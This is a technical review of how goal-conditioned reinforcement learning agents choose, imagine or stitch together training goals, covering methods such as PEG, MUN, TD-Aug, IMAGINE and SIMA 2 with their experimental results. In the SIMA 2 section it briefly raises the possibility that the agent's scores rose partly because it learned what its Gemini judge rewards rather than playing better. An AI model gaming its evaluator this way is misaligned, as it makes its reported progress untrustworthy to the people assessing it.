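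PEG sometimes chose unreachable goals. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, it set some goals inside a wall about a fifth of the way through training, but these disappeared as the policy and world model improved. A feasibility filter would have rejected them. Such goals do less harm in PEG because it uses them only as commands for gathering data, while the achiever's training in imagination uses states from the replay buffer.

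Hu and colleagues built every method in their comparison on LEXA's world model and hid the test goals during training. On the hardest task, stacking three blocks, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time, while their versions of Skew-Fit and MEGA, LEXA itself and the explorer alone almost never succeeded. All the methods learned simpler skills such as picking up a block. Halfway through training in the four-legged robot's maze, PEG had recorded about 68,000 states in the furthest area, and MEGA had recorded about 3,000.

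LEXA did worse than a version that gathered all its real data with the explorer. The practice trials meant to correct the world model apparently helped less than more exploration would have, at least on tasks chosen because they require a lot of exploration. Pursuing a goal before exploring could also be a disadvantage when the goals were poorly chosen. On the walker, the explorer alone sometimes beat both MEGA and Skew-Fit, which used the same explorer after pursuing a goal.

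Hu and colleagues tested versions of PEG in the maze with parts removed or changed. Without the exploration phase, its success rate was 0%. It also did worse with random goals, or with the highest-scoring goals from the replay buffer, than when the full method chose goals freely. All these agents received positions and joint angles instead of images, so the results don't show whether choosing goals this way works as well with camera images.

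PEG relies on the world model most heavily where the agent has the least data. *Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Cui and Zhu, 2024) found that some of PEG's goals look promising in the model but lead to little exploration in reality. The paper's method, CE², groups states that the current policy can easily travel between, takes candidate goals from the edges of these groups, and then applies PEG's score to them. With the test goals hidden during training, CE² clearly beat PEG and MEGA on five of six tasks and matched them on the sixth, a simple maze.

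A high exploration score can also lead the agent away from useful practice. When a simulated hand had to rotate a block in its palm, CE² often pursued states where the block fell out, because the explorer's value function gave them high scores. A version that picked goals at random from the edges of the groups did better on this task. It explored more evenly and spent more time learning to handle the block.

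### Practising the way back

Outward exploration produces unbalanced recordings. If the arm always starts with the puck in the middle and pushes it towards an edge, the world model is trained on many outward pushes but few pushes back to the middle or from one edge to another. An achiever trained in that model may do badly when a person asks for one of the rarer pushes.

*Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (Duan, Mao and Zhu, 2024) introduced MUN, in which the agent picks two states from its recordings and pursues them one after the other. This sometimes takes it backwards along an earlier route and sometimes across from one route to another, so it practises both kinds of movement. The second goal replaces the exploration phase, so MUN needs neither an explorer nor an ensemble.

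The agent looks for states where something important happens, such as gripping or releasing a block. To find them, it searches its recordings for the actions that differ most from one another and saves the states in which they occurred. For most tasks, it keeps a list of 20 such states.

MUN alternates practice on goals it proposes itself with episodes that pursue goals from the environment, and it takes the states for its list from those episodes. The methods it was compared with also received the environment's goals. On three-block stacking, MUN's success rate exceeded 95%, while the others reached around 60%.

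Duan, Mao and Zhu then tested the agent on new pairings of start and goal. For stacking, they set up 15 stages by hand and had the agent try to get from each stage to each of the 15, including from a finished stack back to separate blocks. The agent made ten attempts at each of the 225 pairings. They ran similar tests with 1,024 pairings of positions in a maze and 144 pairings for the walker.

| Method | Stacking and unstacking | Maze | Walker |
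|---|---|---|---|
| MUN | 95% | 96% | 89% |
| MUN with states picked at fixed intervals | 81% | 89% | 73% |
| Environment goals only | 56% | 75% | 67% |
| MEGA with environment goals | 42% | 94% | 81% |
| PEG with environment goals | 47% | 93% | 62% |

In stacking, most of the improvement over using only the environment's goals came from travelling between recorded states. Even when the states were picked at fixed intervals, success rose from 56% to 81%. Choosing the states by their actions added another 14 points. In the maze, MEGA and PEG did almost as well as MUN.

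These pairings were less new to MUN than to the other agents. MUN practises moving between stages of the task, so it may have met many of the pairings, or similar ones, in training. The result is strong evidence that practice in both directions helps an agent work in both directions, but it doesn't show how MUN would handle a stage absent from its recordings. The walker tests give some evidence about longer distances. The environment goals in training were 13 or 16 metres from the start, and the tests included positions up to 28 metres away, though the agent may have gone that far while exploring in training.

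Duan, Mao and Zhu attribute the improvement to a more accurate world model. Over whole imagined stacking episodes, MUN's average prediction error was 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.95 for the methods without its two-goal practice. Accuracy cannot be the full explanation, because PEG had a lower error (0.70) than the agent with only environment goals (0.94) but reached fewer stacking goals.

MUN has no filter for infeasible goals. In the sliding task, the arm cannot fetch a puck that has gone out of reach, so a goal of sliding it back wastes the attempt. The model learns to give such movements a low probability, but the agent still sets them as goals.

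### Training without resets

Most of the experiments so far reset the robot and the objects to a starting position after each episode. With a real robot, a person or another machine has to do this. Without resets, a puck that ends up in a corner stays there until the arm gets it out.

*Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) first adapted PEG to run continuously. The adapted version did better than earlier methods designed for training without resets, but it explored too widely. When a four-legged robot had to learn to walk from the centre of a room to its upper right corner, it covered the whole room almost evenly and spent much of its time in places the task didn't require.

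The paper's method, MoReFree, mixes exploration with practice on the task. With probability 0.2, the agent pursues a test goal and then a typical starting position, exploring for a while after each. Otherwise it pursues a goal that PEG chooses. The achiever's imagined practice uses a similar mixture of goals: 10% test goals, 10% starting positions and 80% states from the replay buffer.

Both world-model methods beat the earlier ones on seven of eight simulated tasks, even though some of those earlier methods had demonstrations or a reward from the environment. On the three hardest tasks, MoReFree outperformed the adapted PEG by 45% (pushing a block), 13% (picking up a block and placing it) and 36% (walking across the room). In these environments it collected 1.3 to 5 times as much data near the starting and goal positions. It also learned to get blocks out of corners and return them to the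 centre of the table.

Practising only the task made performance worse, so the agent still needed PEG's exploratory goals. It also did poorly if it gathered data near the task without practising those goals in imagination, or practised them without gathering the data. The remaining task, closing a door, was hard for both world-model methods. Yang and colleagues suspect that predicting the door's movement is harder than learning the right action. World models can also fail on data unlike their training data, a problem that *AnyGoal* (2026) studies.

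MoReFree must know the test goals and starting positions in advance, so it is less general than LEXA or PEG. Like DISCOVER and Cago, it gives up some goal coverage to practise more on the goals a person will request. Duan and colleagues explain that Cago's goal-reaching policy also trains in a world model's imagined episodes.

An agent can also explore without a separate explorer. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) analyses an agent that gathers all its data while pursuing one difficult goal, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals along the way. The agent also trains its policy on other states as goals, so pursuing one goal provides data for learning to reach many. As with MoReFree, someone must choose the goal before training starts.

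## Imagining goals never reached by recombining past experience

An agent that can explore fills gaps in its experience by trying something new. Many robots instead learn only from a fixed set of recordings made by people or by earlier policies, so any new practice goals have to come from what those recordings contain.

In the earlier case, some recordings show the arm pushing the puck from the left of the table (A) to the middle (B), others show it pushing the puck from the middle to the right (C), and none shows it pushing the puck all the way from A to C. Getting from A to C requires stitching, and relabelling within a recording never gives the policy an example that starts at A with C as its goal.

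### Why more recordings don't help

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) studied how this gap affects goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, a simple and popular way to learn from recordings. Cloning trains the policy to output the action recorded in a given state when the goal is a later state from the same recording. GCSL, one of the methods compared with LEXA, learns this way.

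Methods that learn a value function can bridge the gap because, unlike cloning, they update the value of a state using the value of the next state, which may reflect what the agent learned from other recordings. Once the agent has learned that C is reachable from B, an update on the push from A to B carries that value back to A, provided the agent sometimes trains on that push with C as the goal.

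To define the gap, Ghugare and colleagues assume that several policies $\beta_j$ made the recordings, with one policy in control for the whole of each recording. They then define a mixture policy $\beta$, which acts in each state as the recordings do on average:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_j w_j(s)\,\beta_j(a \mid s)$$

Here $w_j(s)$ is the share of the recorded visits to $s$ that came from policy $\beta_j$. Starting from A, the mixture policy pushes the puck to B. The recorded pushes at B all go right, so the policy then pushes the puck to C, which no recording reaches from A. The mixture policy visits each state as often as the recordings do, but the states that come after a given state can differ. Ghugare and colleagues measure the gap as the difference between a policy's success on start-goal pairs drawn from the mixture policy and its success on pairs drawn from single recordings. More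 data from the same $\beta_j$ cannot supply the pair of A and C, because its probability in any one recording is zero.

They found that a standard collection of maze recordings, intended partly as a test of stitching, already contained most of its test pairs, which may explain why cloning had scored well on it. In their own recordings, each policy stayed within one region of the maze, and the tests required routes between regions. Two established cloning methods struggled on these tests: RvS, which uses a plain network, and the decision transformer, which also uses the recent history of states and actions. Training the decision transformer on ten times as much data (10 million steps) improved it very little, and adding layers had no effect. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) likewise describes the decision transformer as falling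 short at stitching.

Their remedy changes only the goals. Before training, a clustering algorithm sorts all the recorded states into groups of neighbours. For some training examples, the method picks another state from the same group as the original goal and takes a new goal from later in that state's recording. For example, if the original example is a push from A with a goal near B, the other state could be the start of a recording from B to C, and the new goal could be C. The policy then learns that when it is at A and the goal is C, it should push right.

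This raised success by a factor of up to 2.5. RvS improved in five of six mazes and on all four tasks with camera images, where the groups came from plain pixel distance. But each new goal joins only two recordings, and the method needs a distance measure that identifies neighbouring states. Two points on either side of a thin wall have similar coordinates, but the agent cannot step from one to the other. In the tabletop tasks, two images with the arm in the same posture may be grouped together even though the puck is in different places, and the method would then join recordings that don't meet.

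### Sampling the mixture policy's futures

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, replace the groups with a generative model. Their method, TD-Aug, learns to sample states that the mixture policy could reach, however many recordings the route would have to join. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the distribution of these future states is

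$$M^{\beta}(X \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, \Pr(s_{k+1} \in X \mid s, a, \beta)$$

This is the probability that the agent is in the set of states $X$ at a randomly drawn future moment if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\beta$. Nearer moments are more likely to be drawn, and the average moment drawn is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away.

No recording follows the mixture policy from start to finish, so the model can't learn this distribution by copying examples of it. It learns from a relation between neighbouring states instead:

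$$M^{\beta}(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[M^{\beta}(\cdot \mid s',a')\big]$$

Here $P$ gives the next state $s'$, and $a'$ is an action the mixture policy takes there. A small part of the training target is the real next state, and the rest is the model's own prediction from that state. Researchers call this use of the model's own predictions bootstrapping.

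Suppose each push takes one step, the puck stays at C once it gets there, and $\gamma = 0.9$. After a push to the right from B, every future state is C. After a push to the right from A, the future state is B with probability 0.1 and is otherwise sampled from the prediction for B, so it is C with probability 0.9. A model trained only on later states from the same recording would predict B every time.

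To produce a sample, the model starts with random noise and shifts it in about ten small steps until it becomes a plausible state. That state can be hundreds of movements away. An ordinary world model would have to chain hundreds of predictions to get as far, and its errors would build up.

Bootstrapping gets harder as the horizon grows. In the point mazes, where the agent is a simple moving point, Lawson and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.998, for an average of 500 steps. The real next state then makes up only 0.2% of the target. To bring in more real data, they also train on states from further along the same recording, chosen with a second discount factor $\omega = 0.99$, and let the bootstrapped prediction start from there. The target has three parts, with these weights:

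$$\underbrace{(1-\gamma)}_{\text{next state: } 0.2\%} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma\,\tfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\omega}}_{\text{later recorded state: } 20.0\%} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma\,\tfrac{\gamma-\omega}{1-\omega}}_{\text{model's prediction: } 79.8\%}$$

Real states now make up about a fifth of the target. This introduces some bias, because the later recorded states come from one policy instead of the mixture.

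### What cloning learns from imagined goals

Once the generator is trained, TD-Aug clones actions as before, but takes half the goals from the recording and half from the generator. It always copies the recorded action. If the recording shows a push to the right at A and the generator produces C as the goal, the policy learns to push right at A to reach C.

This does not necessarily contradict Zhou, Dong and Kao's findings that distant goals harm imitation and that goals from unrelated data harm every algorithm they tested. TD-Aug generates each imagined goal from the recorded state and action, so even a distant one can carry some information about which action to take. The other half of the goals come from the recordings and tend to be closer. In testing, Zhou, Dong and Kao's policies also received nearby subgoals from a planner, so they did not need practice on distant goals, whereas a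 TD-Aug policy receives the distant goal itself.

Lawson and colleagues prove that, if every goal is imagined and the samples are exact, cloning is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\beta},\; a \sim \beta,\; g \sim d^{\beta}}\left[\frac{Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)}{d^{\beta}(g)}\,\log \pi(a \mid s,g)\right]$$

where $d^{\beta}(g)$ is how often the mixture policy visits $g$. The proof uses the link between values and future states that Eysenbach and colleagues described. With a reward for being at the goal, $Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)$ is the density of $M^{\beta}$ at $g$ divided by $1-\gamma$. Drawing goals from $M^{\beta}$ therefore has the same effect, up to a constant, as drawing them from $d^{\beta}$ and weighting each one by $Q^{\beta}/d^{\beta}$.

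The policy that maximises this expression chooses actions in proportion to $\beta(a \mid s)\,Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)$. Suppose half the recorded pushes at A go right and half go left, and that C makes up 60% of the futures after a push to the right and 20% after a push to the left. With C as the goal, the cloned policy pushes right 75% of the time. This is better than the recorded 50%, but always pushing right would be better still. The change is one step of policy improvement, because $Q^{\beta}$ measures the outcome of each action when the mixture policy takes over afterwards. Lawson and colleagues' experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions, since they use an even mix of real and imagined goals and an imperfect generator.

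### How much stitched goals help

The tests come from OGBench, a benchmark for learning from recordings how to reach goals. In its stitching mazes, each recording covers at most four cells, and the test goals can be on the far side of the maze. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs in the point mazes.

| Point maze | Cloning alone | Imagined goals, no stitching | Goals from a one-step world model | TD-Aug | QRL |
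|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55% | 70% | 94% | 99% | 88% |
| Large | 26% | 28% | 51% | 97% | 89% |
| Giant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| With teleports | 44% | 48% | 40% | 66% | 2% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 46% | 79% | 58% |

The column without stitching controls for the effect of extra samples. Its generator learned only from later states in the same recording, so it supplied new samples but no goals from outside that recording. It raised the average by six points, compared with 48 for TD-Aug, so nearly all of the improvement came from joining recordings. Ghugare and colleagues' grouping method averaged 50%. A version of TD-Aug that bootstrapped from the next state alone averaged 45% and never succeeded in the giant maze, so the extra recorded states matter too.

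In the giant maze, TD-Aug's result varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 17 points) and only equalled that of QRL, an earlier method that learns a travel distance between states and doesn't imagine goals. TD-Aug's higher overall average comes largely from the maze in which black holes send the agent to random exits, where QRL almost always failed. Lawson and colleagues collected the point-maze recordings again because the original ones often continued after the agent had reached its goal and stopped. They report that the other methods did about as well or slightly better on the new recordings.

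The evidence is weaker for mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot sees only images. TD-Aug raised average success from 29% to 56%, but the 29% belongs to a policy that processes images through a separately trained autoencoder. An ordinary cloning policy without the autoencoder scored 45%. Adding imagined goals without stitching raised the autoencoder policy's success to 40%. HIQL, an earlier method that learns values and sets subgoals, outperformed TD-Aug with 69%.

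HIQL does much worse on manipulation. Lawson and colleagues made recordings that each contain a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, and then tested policies on tasks that need several actions in a row. HIQL averaged 2%, cloning alone 13% and TD-Aug 52%. TD-Aug's score was higher than the 44% that cloning reached when trained on the benchmark's original, longer recordings. The goals in these tests were given as task-relevant features, not images. Because such short recordings end before showing what the next action would be, the researchers trained another network to propose one for the generator.

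Imagined goals can also help value learning. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced, averaged 4% in the point mazes when it learned from later states in the same recording. The average rose to 36% when Lawson and colleagues also trained its value function on TD-Aug's goals.

The maze tests use new pairings of start and goal, but other recordings pass through the same places. The generator learns to return states that the mixture policy could visit, so if no recording shows the puck near the table's edge, nothing in its training leads TD-Aug to propose a goal there.

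### Building new goals out of words

Language lets an agent describe outcomes that are not in its recorded experience. An agent that has lifted a red cup and a blue plate can form the phrase "lift the blue cup" without having seen a blue cup. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent called IMAGINE that sets itself such goals.

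The IMAGINE agent acts in a simple two-dimensional world with three objects in each scene, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. It can move around, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. At the end of each episode, a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent has achieved, for example "you grasp red cat". The agent keeps these descriptions as goals. The world has 256 achievable goals. Colas and colleagues reserve 64 of them for testing, and the caregiver never mentions these.

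To invent goals, the agent looks for pairs of known sentences that differ in one word. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it infers that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable. If it also knows "grasp green tree", it can produce "grow green tree". Applying this rule to all the training sentences generates 136 new ones, of which 56 are test goals. The other 80 are ungrammatical, such as "go bottom top", or impossible, such as "grow red lamp".

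Nobody tells the agent whether it has achieved an imagined goal, so it has to judge for itself. It trains a reward function, a network that takes a scene and a sentence and outputs yes or no. The training uses the caregiver's descriptions of a scene as positive examples and known sentences that the caregiver left out as negative ones. The network scores each object separately and outputs yes if any object fits the sentence. Once the network has learned what growth looks like in animals and what a tree is, it can often recognise a growing tree without any examples of one.

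The agent takes half of its goals from the caregiver's descriptions and imagines the other half. It also relabels old experience with both kinds of goal. Averaged over ten runs, it achieved 76% of the test goals with imagined goals and 51% without them.

The example of growing plants shows why practising imagined goals helps. In this world, animals grow when given food or water, but plants grow only when given water, and the caregiver never describes a growing plant. Before the agent imagined any goals, it brought plants food and water equally often, as it had learned to do with animals. Once it started trying to grow plants, the reward function gave a reward only when the plant had grown, and the agent shifted towards water. However, the caregiver made this easier by placing the plant and some water in the scene whenever the agent chose this goal, while food appeared only by chance.

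Colas and colleagues also varied the rule for inventing goals. When the agent could imagine only half as many of the test goals, with the same proportion of useless sentences, it still improved significantly. It did about as well on plant goals it had never imagined as on those it had. But when they kept all the useful sentences and doubled the number of useless ones, the improvement was no longer significant. Random strings of words did not help. In this experiment, the share of imagined goals that were possible mattered more than how many of the test goals they included.

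The benefit also depended on the network's structure. IMAGINE's policy processes every object with the same small network, so what it learns about one object carries over to others. A policy that processed the whole scene at once achieved 15% of the test goals with imagination and 17% without. The caregiver never used the word "flower", so the agent could not imagine goals involving one, and its reward function generalised poorly to those goals.

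IMAGINE receives a list of the objects and their properties, so it never has to find them in an image. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that the sentences IMAGINE learns are simplified and follow fixed patterns. In ordinary language, swapping words this way might produce a much larger share of impossible goals.

### Large pretrained models as a source of goals

Training on large amounts of text and images already gives a model some information about which tasks make sense in a given scene. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that uses Google's Gemini models for this information. The agent is itself a small Gemini model that the team trained further on recordings of people playing video games. It receives images of the screen and controls the game with keyboard and mouse commands.

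For self-directed practice, a second Gemini model uses the current state of the game to propose a task that the agent can probably achieve. A third scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. The task-setting model can also use the agent's past performance to focus on its weaker skills. Here the pretrained model does supply training goals, and it also filters them for feasibility and difficulty.

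The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game left out of the agent's earlier training. When Gemini set the tasks, the agent learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. When the researchers then gave it instructions by hand to see how far it could progress, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. They did not compare Gemini's tasks with randomly chosen ones or with a list written by people, so it is unclear how much the choice of tasks contributed.

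Another experiment in ASKA shows that a fixed list can also work well. The agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks, but after training it scored above 50 points on all of them. Its average score passed that of experienced human players. But the same kind of Gemini judge provided both the training signal and these scores, so some of the rise could come from learning what the judge scores highly rather than from playing better. Progress through the game is a more independent measure.

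The team also trained the agent in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces interactive scenes from a description or an image. The agent practised tasks in city scenes, mostly finding its way to objects, and was tested in natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. This is evidence that practice in one kind of scene can carry over to another, but not that self-set goals help, because *SIMA 2* describes a fixed division into training and test tasks and does not say that Gemini proposed them.

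A robot can also use imagination to reach a goal that a person has chosen, instead of setting its own. In *Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the robot receives a photograph of the desired result, and a world model generates images of the stages between the current view and the photograph. The images are close together in time at first and further apart towards the goal. A second network uses the world model's internal features to choose movements.

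After training on demonstrations, a robot using Act2Goal wrote words on a whiteboard with a 93% success rate for words in its training data and 90% for new words, which combined letters it already knew how to write. When the researchers replaced the widely spaced future images with a fixed, short planning horizon, success on new words of seven letters or more fell from 88% to 0%. Act2Goal did less well at arranging desserts, where success fell from 75% to 48% with unfamiliar desserts, plates and backgrounds. In simulation under unfamiliar conditions, it outperformed the other methods on three of four tasks. On the fourth, moving a can, it succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 42% for a version of the robot model π0.5 that takes goal images.

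Act2Goal can also keep learning on the robot. It attempts a task, relabels each short stretch of movement with the view the robot reached at the end, and trains on the result. This training does not use the imagined images as goals. Practice raised success at putting a bottle into a cup holder, a task missing from the demonstrations, from 30% to 90%. Only the 30% measures how well the robot handled a novel goal, because the 90% came after it had practised that task.

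## Experiments that vary training coverage and test on new goals

The most direct way to measure how much a wider range of training goals helps is to train two copies of the same agent, one on a narrow range and one on a wide range, and give both the same test. Papers that introduce a new goal sampler rarely include this comparison. Their purpose is to present a better agent, and a new sampler changes several things besides the range of goals.

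Suppose one robot arm practises pushing a puck all over the table and another keeps to the centre, and the first does better when a person asks for a spot near the edge. Practice on goals near the edge may be the reason, but the two arms also differ in other ways. The first arm's commands took the puck to new places, so its buffer holds different pushes. If it uses a VAE, the encoder has seen the edge of the table and may give a more accurate reward there. If both arms had the same number of episodes, the first spent fewer on each part of the table. The goal near the edge may also no longer be new to the first arm by the end of training. TD-Aug's control, which kept the generated goals but removed the stitching, avoids some of these problems, but few papers include anything like it.

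Experiments that vary training coverage are easier to run with fixed recordings because researchers choose their contents and the agent cannot add to them. Most of the controlled evidence comes from such recordings, so it applies only indirectly to agents that propose their own goals.

### Practice in one quadrant

Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, ran a nearly ideal experiment with an agent that gathers its own data. A simulated arm had to push a block to a goal position or pick it up and place it there. In training, the goal's two horizontal offsets came from the range $[0, r]$, which covers one quadrant of the workspace. In testing, they came from $[-r, r]$, which covers all four quadrants, so about three quarters of the test goals lay outside the range of goals the agent was given in training.

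They compared ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning with a version that has rotational symmetry built into its networks. If someone rotates the block and the goal together by some angle $\rho$, the best movement rotates by the same angle and its value stays the same:

$$\pi^*(\rho s, \rho g) = \rho\,\pi^*(s,g), \qquad Q^*(\rho s, \rho a, \rho g) = Q^*(s,a,g)$$

The networks satisfy these equations for eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. These include the quarter turns that map the practised quadrant onto the other three, so on a perfectly symmetric table, practice in that quadrant would also serve as practice in the others.

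Both versions did worse than when they had practised over the whole workspace. The symmetric version stayed ahead and varied less between runs. Tangri and colleagues show these results as learning curves, without success rates, and the symmetric version was also ahead after full practice, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss the symmetry prevented. They don't explain why the symmetric version also did worse, but it may be because an arm fixed to one side of a table cannot move equally well in every direction.

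The experiment may also understate the harm of narrow practice, because only the commands were limited to one quadrant. The policy's updates used random states from the buffer as goals, and in some of those states the block could have been outside that quadrant.

Their experiments with recorded demonstrations give clearer numbers, though they vary the amount of data, not its range. With 10 demonstrations of a pushing task, the symmetric version succeeded 60% of the time and the ordinary one 45%. With 50 demonstrations, the rates were 73% and 68%. On a simpler reaching task, the symmetric version's lead shrank from 33 percentage points with 5 demonstrations to 7 points with 10. Built-in symmetry seems to make up for missing experience, so it helps less when there are more demonstrations.

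### Withholding half the table

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) withheld goals from nine sets of simulated recordings. For one pushing task, they kept only the 5,000 trajectories, each 50 steps long, in which the block stayed on the right half of the table. They tested every combination of sides, with 200 random goals per test and five training runs.

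| Method | Right to right (in the data) | Right to left | Left to right | Left to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 96.2% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| GoFAR | 95.9% | 43.8% | 59.7% | 32.5% |
| CQL with relabelling | 83.3% | 46.2% | 40.4% | 34.9% |
| GCSL | 82.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

GOAT is the paper's own method, shown here in the stronger of its two versions. It clones recorded actions but gives more weight to those that its value networks rate highly. GoFAR, an earlier method, also weights the actions it clones. CQL is a value-learning method that deliberately lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data.

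The fairest comparison is between the first and last columns, because pushes within the left half mirror pushes within the right half and so should be about as hard. Neither the starts nor the goals of the left-half pushes appear in the recordings. GOAT scored about 21 points lower on the left than on the right, and GoFAR scored 63 points lower, although the two did equally well on the right. A high score inside the covered range is therefore weak evidence of good performance outside it.

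GOAT averaged 71% success over all 17 tests with withheld starts or goals, compared with 91% on the nine tests inside the covered range. Some of the withheld goals are also harder, which accounts for part of the gap. When the arm had to slide a puck to distant targets after training on near ones, GOAT's success fell from 77% to 25%. Training a comparison agent on the full range would have separated the effect of difficulty from that of coverage, but Yang and colleagues did not do this.

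GOAT's parts were added in sequence to measure which ones helped. On the withheld tests, plain cloning averaged 22%, relabelling raised this to 29%, and giving more weight to better actions raised it to 53%. A later addition, which gave more weight to pairs of state and goal on which five value networks gave differing estimates, added 4.5 points. This part is the most like Skew-Fit's weighting. The gains depend on the order in which the parts were added, but in this experiment choosing which actions to copy clearly mattered more than balancing the goals.

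The paper also proves a bound on how much reward a policy loses, on average over the test pairs, compared with the best policy:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\varepsilon_{\text{copy}} + \varepsilon_{\text{expert}} + d_1(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{S}) + \text{sampling error}\Big]$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. The first two terms in the brackets measure how badly the policy copies the behaviour it imitates and how far that behaviour is from optimal. The third, $d_1$, measures how much the distribution of test pairs $\mathcal{T}$ differs from the distribution of training pairs $\mathcal{S}$. The last term shrinks as the data grows. Yang and colleagues prove that an even spread of training pairs minimises the worst-case value of $d_1$, which supports the kind of uniform distribution that Skew-Fit aims for.

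However, $d_1$ reaches its maximum of 2 when the test and training pairs do not overlap, as with pushes within the left half. With the paper's discount factor of 0.98, the bound is then at least 200 times the largest possible loss. As with Skew-Fit, reweighting cannot help with pairs that never occur in the data. The theorem is a reason to balance the goals the data contains, but it doesn't explain why GOAT did so well on goals the data lacks.

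A simpler experiment suggests an explanation. A point had to move to goals on a circle, and the training data lay mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The best action is always to head straight for the goal, so a network that learns to use the difference between goal and position can reach goals anywhere. With 10 noisy training trajectories, GOAT reached 69% of goals on a circle of radius 20, well outside the data, and with 50 it reached 92%. The same increase in trajectories took CQL from 16% to 75% and GCSL from 12% to 33%. The extra trajectories add data and also cover more places, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of wider coverage.

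### Missing doorways and new mazes

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that kept the amount of training data fixed while changing what it covered. The experiments compared six methods. Four were goal-conditioned: cloning, contrastive reinforcement learning, HIQL, and GCIQL, which learns a value function without hierarchy. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance matches the number of steps between states, and trains a policy to move in any direction through that space. The sixth, PLDM, learns a world model instead of a policy. Before each action, it searches for a series of actions whose predicted latent states stay close to the goal.

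The first experiment used two rooms joined by a door, with the start in one room and the goal in the other. Normally, about 35% of the recorded trajectories passed through the door. Sobal and colleagues replaced these recordings with ones that never did, keeping the total at 3 million steps. The success rates of the four goal-conditioned methods fell from 86–96% to 8–26%. PLDM's fell from 80% to 34%, while HILP's stayed at 100%.

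These are new pairings of start and goal, since the recordings cover both rooms. They are harder than the earlier example in which one push ends at B and another starts there. Here, no recorded step crosses the doorway, so the agent also has to work out that it can pass through the gap.

Shorter recordings caused similar problems. The longest journey takes about 90 steps. When Sobal and colleagues cut the recordings from 91 steps to as few as 16, again with about 3 million steps in total, the goal-conditioned methods failed. Drawing training goals at random from other recordings didn't help, because it added goals without adding examples of how to reach them. HILP and PLDM did much better, probably because short trips are enough to learn directions or the effects of actions.

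In the second experiment, the researchers varied the walls. They generated small mazes on a 4-by-4 grid, trained agents on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, always with a million steps in total, and tested each agent on 40 new layouts. Each new maze combines familiar pieces of wall and corridor in an unfamiliar way, so the agent needs a new route even to a familiar position. PLDM generalised to the new mazes after training on only five layouts, while the other methods failed. All six methods had reached at least 97% when they trained and tested on a single maze. With five training layouts, every method except PLDM also got worse as the test mazes became less like the training ones.

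HILP handled the missing doorway perfectly but failed with new walls, so success on one kind of new goal does not guarantee success on another. PLDM generalized better than HILP, but it took about 13 seconds to run an episode that a GCIQL policy finished in 0.12 seconds. It was also the weakest of the six methods when the recordings were plentiful and good. All of these tests involve a point moving through a simple maze, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to physical robots.

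### Wide coverage with poor recordings

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides several sets of recordings for the same mazes, with the same test goals. The "navigate" recordings are long trips towards random goals. The "stitch" recordings are trips of at most four cells. The "explore" recordings cover the maze widely, but the agent in them changes direction at random every 10 steps and its actions are very noisy. The table shows success rates for a simulated four-legged robot, averaged over eight training runs.

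| Maze and recordings | Cloning | Contrastive RL | QRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, navigate | 29% | 95% | 88% | 96% |
| Medium, stitch | 45% | 53% | 59% | 94% |
| Medium, explore | 2% | 3% | 1% | 37% |
| Large, navigate | 24% | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Large, stitch | 3% | 11% | 18% | 67% |
| Large, explore | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With the stitch recordings, the tests again require new pairings of start and goal, and performance drops more when the agent has to join more pieces. In the giant maze, start and goal can be up to 30 blocks apart, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025). HIQL's score there fell from 65% to 2%.

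Agents trained on the explore recordings did even worse, despite the recordings' wide coverage. An agent can have data from all over a maze and still fail if that data rarely shows purposeful movement. But the three sets also differ in trajectory length and quality, and in which way of choosing training goals worked best. For policies, Park and colleagues usually got better results with goals from later in the same recording, except on the stitch and explore sets. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of coverage less well than the experiment with the missing doorway.

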